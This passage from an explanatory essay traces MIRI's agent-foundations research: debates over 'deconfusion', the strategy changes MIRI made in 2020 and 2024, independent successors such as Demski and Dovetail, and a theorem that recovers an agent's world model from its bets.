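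A commenter called aysja answered both examples. In *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger reasoned that the hereditary material must be stable, like a crystal, but that a crystal with one repeating pattern could hold very little information. He therefore predicted an "aperiodic crystal", a stable structure without a repeating pattern. Watson and Crick both said the book had influenced them. At the time many biologists expected the hereditary molecule to be a protein, and a cell contains an enormous number of proteins, so it helped to have some idea of what to look for.

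On relativity, aysja argued that once we have a concept, it is easy to underestimate how hard it was to find. Darwin took more than a year to get from the idea that breeders change animals by selecting them to the idea that nature does something similar. The commenter, who had studied neuroscience, also thought Kwa's neuroscientists had drawn the wrong lesson from their own field. A century of ever finer measurements has produced a vast literature on the structure of the human cortex, but aysja had found almost nothing in it about whether different parts of the cortex run the same algorithm. Without knowing how the structures relate to what the cortex computes, researchers can't tell which measurements matter.

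The comment changed Kwa's mind about relativity. He had assumed that the hard part was finding the equations for how moving clocks and rulers behave, and that the drift of satellite clocks would have made those equations obvious. But Hendrik Lorentz had worked them out by 1904, and Einstein was still needed to produce the theory in 1905. Kwa added that physicists would never have built gravitational wave detectors without relativity, so some of the data he had imagined depended on the theory.

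He conceded less about biology. Schrödinger's influence seemed important to him, but he didn't think becoming less confused would lead to a cure for cancer. Biologists know dozens of genes that can cause cancer and many ways organisms defend themselves, and one simple theory seems unlikely to cover them all. Another reader objected that DNA is not crystallised inside living cells, so Schrödinger's argument from stability looks wrong. The objection seems fair if we take "crystal" literally, but biologists could still use Schrödinger's prediction of a stable molecule with an irregular sequence.

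Kwa came to think that deconfusion is most valuable early in a field's life and becomes less valuable as people do more of it, until experiments and engineering are more useful. He found it hard to tell what stage AI is at. Researchers are still confused about basic concepts such as agency, which suggests an early stage, yet machine learning is a huge field that has achieved impressive things with little theory. He also thought that engineering might be enough to build powerful AI but not to align it. The examples of DNA and relativity don't settle how much simple theory there is to find about minds, since they are famous partly because simple theories turned out to exist.

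### How the research might help

Issa Rice and Manheim (2022) reviewed the case for MIRI's research in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*. "Highly reliable agent designs" is another name for much of agent foundations. They found that supporters and critics were often discussing different arguments, and they distinguished four ways the research might help.

| Argument | What the research would provide | A common reply |
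|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | some understanding of how AI systems could fail | it could also help people build powerful AI sooner |
| Deconfusion | clearer concepts, which help people notice and fix safety problems | other research clears up confusion too, and rough concepts may be too far removed from real systems |
| Precise specification | a theory exact enough to build at least one capable system that people understand | good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory |
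| Prediction | a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | the same, and the demand is much greater |

The difference between the last two is like the difference between "there is a bridge we can prove safe" and "we can prove of any bridge whether it is safe". Critics have mostly attacked the idea of an exact theory. Daniel Dewey, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pointed out that Solomonoff's theory of prediction is very close to this kind of research and doesn't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. But MIRI's staff have mainly argued for deconfusion. Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who had argued for prediction, though John Wentworth, who worked elsewhere, had. They quote Abram Demski denying that there is a true rationality or a true decision theory "out there in the world". Demski worked on agent foundations because he was still confused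 even after accepting that.

Showing that nobody will find an exact theory therefore doesn't refute the argument from deconfusion. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raises the more relevant objection that a rough theory can't support the further steps needed to reach a real system. Each step adds an assumption that the theory left out nothing important, and with several steps, one of the assumptions is likely to be false.

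The best evidence on MIRI's side may be the problems it named. Soares lists early statements of several, including corrigibility, the problem of designing an AI system that lets people correct it. A clear statement of a problem can be useful even without a theory that solves it, because other people can start working on it with their own methods. On the other side, according to Rice and Manheim, Wei Dai gave the risk of speeding up AI as one reason for stopping his research on decision theory.

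### MIRI changes course

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He wasn't sure whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They also thought they were moving too slowly to finish before somebody built powerful AI.

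This verdict covered the projects MIRI had started in 2017, not its public research on agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI named two new theories as its most interesting public work of the year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames derive the boundary between an agent and its environment from how someone chooses to divide up a situation, rather than taking it as given. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong, as Emmy's must be when her world is too big for her to describe.

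MIRI never published the technical details of its private research, so outsiders can't judge which of Soares's three explanations is right or avoid repeating any mistakes it made. This is a serious loss for a project meant to produce understanding that people could pass on, though MIRI had expected some of it.

By the start of 2024 MIRI had made policy and communications its main priorities. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and it no longer expected alignment researchers to succeed in time without such a halt. One staff member dissented, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research and should support regulators with technical work. That June, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave and continue independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield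 significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered redirecting the team or sponsoring it as a separate group, but decided against both.

One reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) found the decision surprising. The point of pausing AI development is to use the extra time, so an organisation that wants a pause has a reason to support the research it thinks people will need. MIRI could answer that a pause has to come first and that its money is limited. Its stated reason depended on how soon it expected powerful AI, so someone who expects it later need not reach the same conclusion. But in 2018 MIRI had aimed to clear up enough confusion before AI became dangerous, and its leaders judged that the strategy was not working by that standard.

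In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee speaking only for themselves still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. A critic wanted MIRI to give concrete reasons to fund it rather than other organisations. Influence on discussions is weak evidence by itself, since confused ideas can be influential too. Soares's test would require showing that people who learned these ideas stopped making particular mistakes.

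### Who does this work now

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Demski wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not found funding, and he asked readers to support him directly. He has gone on working independently. According to his short MATS profile, *Abram Demski*, his approach is still mainly deconfusion, and his recent work models trust. He wants to clarify when people would be justified in trusting an AI system. This is one of the narrower questions that critics of "we are confused about agency" wanted researchers to take up.

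Dovetail, a research group led by Alex Altair, a former MIRI fellow, trains newcomers to agent foundations. It has faced the same shortage of experience that troubled Kwa's team. According to *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, participants in an earlier three-month project spent most of their time learning the background and had little left for research. The first fellows had much the same problem, so Dovetail gave some of them several more months. *Research Fellowship (2026)* advertises a ten-week programme for people in the UK, with projects in areas such as probability and information theory.

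According to Dovetail's description of deconfusion, researchers have strong intuitions that certain concepts should have mathematical definitions with certain provable properties, but the work "hasn't succeeded yet" because they are still very confused about how to think about it.

Its fellows have nevertheless been proving results. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* lists a talk by Santiago Cifuentes, who became a fellow in November 2025. He extends a 2025 theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which shows that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its world.

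The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. We tell the agent that it will press the button 100 times, and that it must first bet on whether the door will open more than k times or at most k times. A competent agent bets on "more" if k is 10 and on "at most" if k is 50. It switches when k is about 30, so an observer can work out the 30% from its bets without looking inside it. The original theorem covers agents that see the whole state of their world and don't choose at random. Cifuentes extends it to agents that may choose at random and see only part of their world.

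This makes one part of Soares's puzzle about the chessboard more precise. If we can work out from an agent's choices how its surroundings respond to its actions, the agent has, in a clear sense, a model of those surroundings. A hunter who believes in forest spirits passes this test if he can tell where deer are likely to be. But a chess program may pass a similar test for chess, so the theorem doesn't explain what makes the hunter's model a model of the real world.
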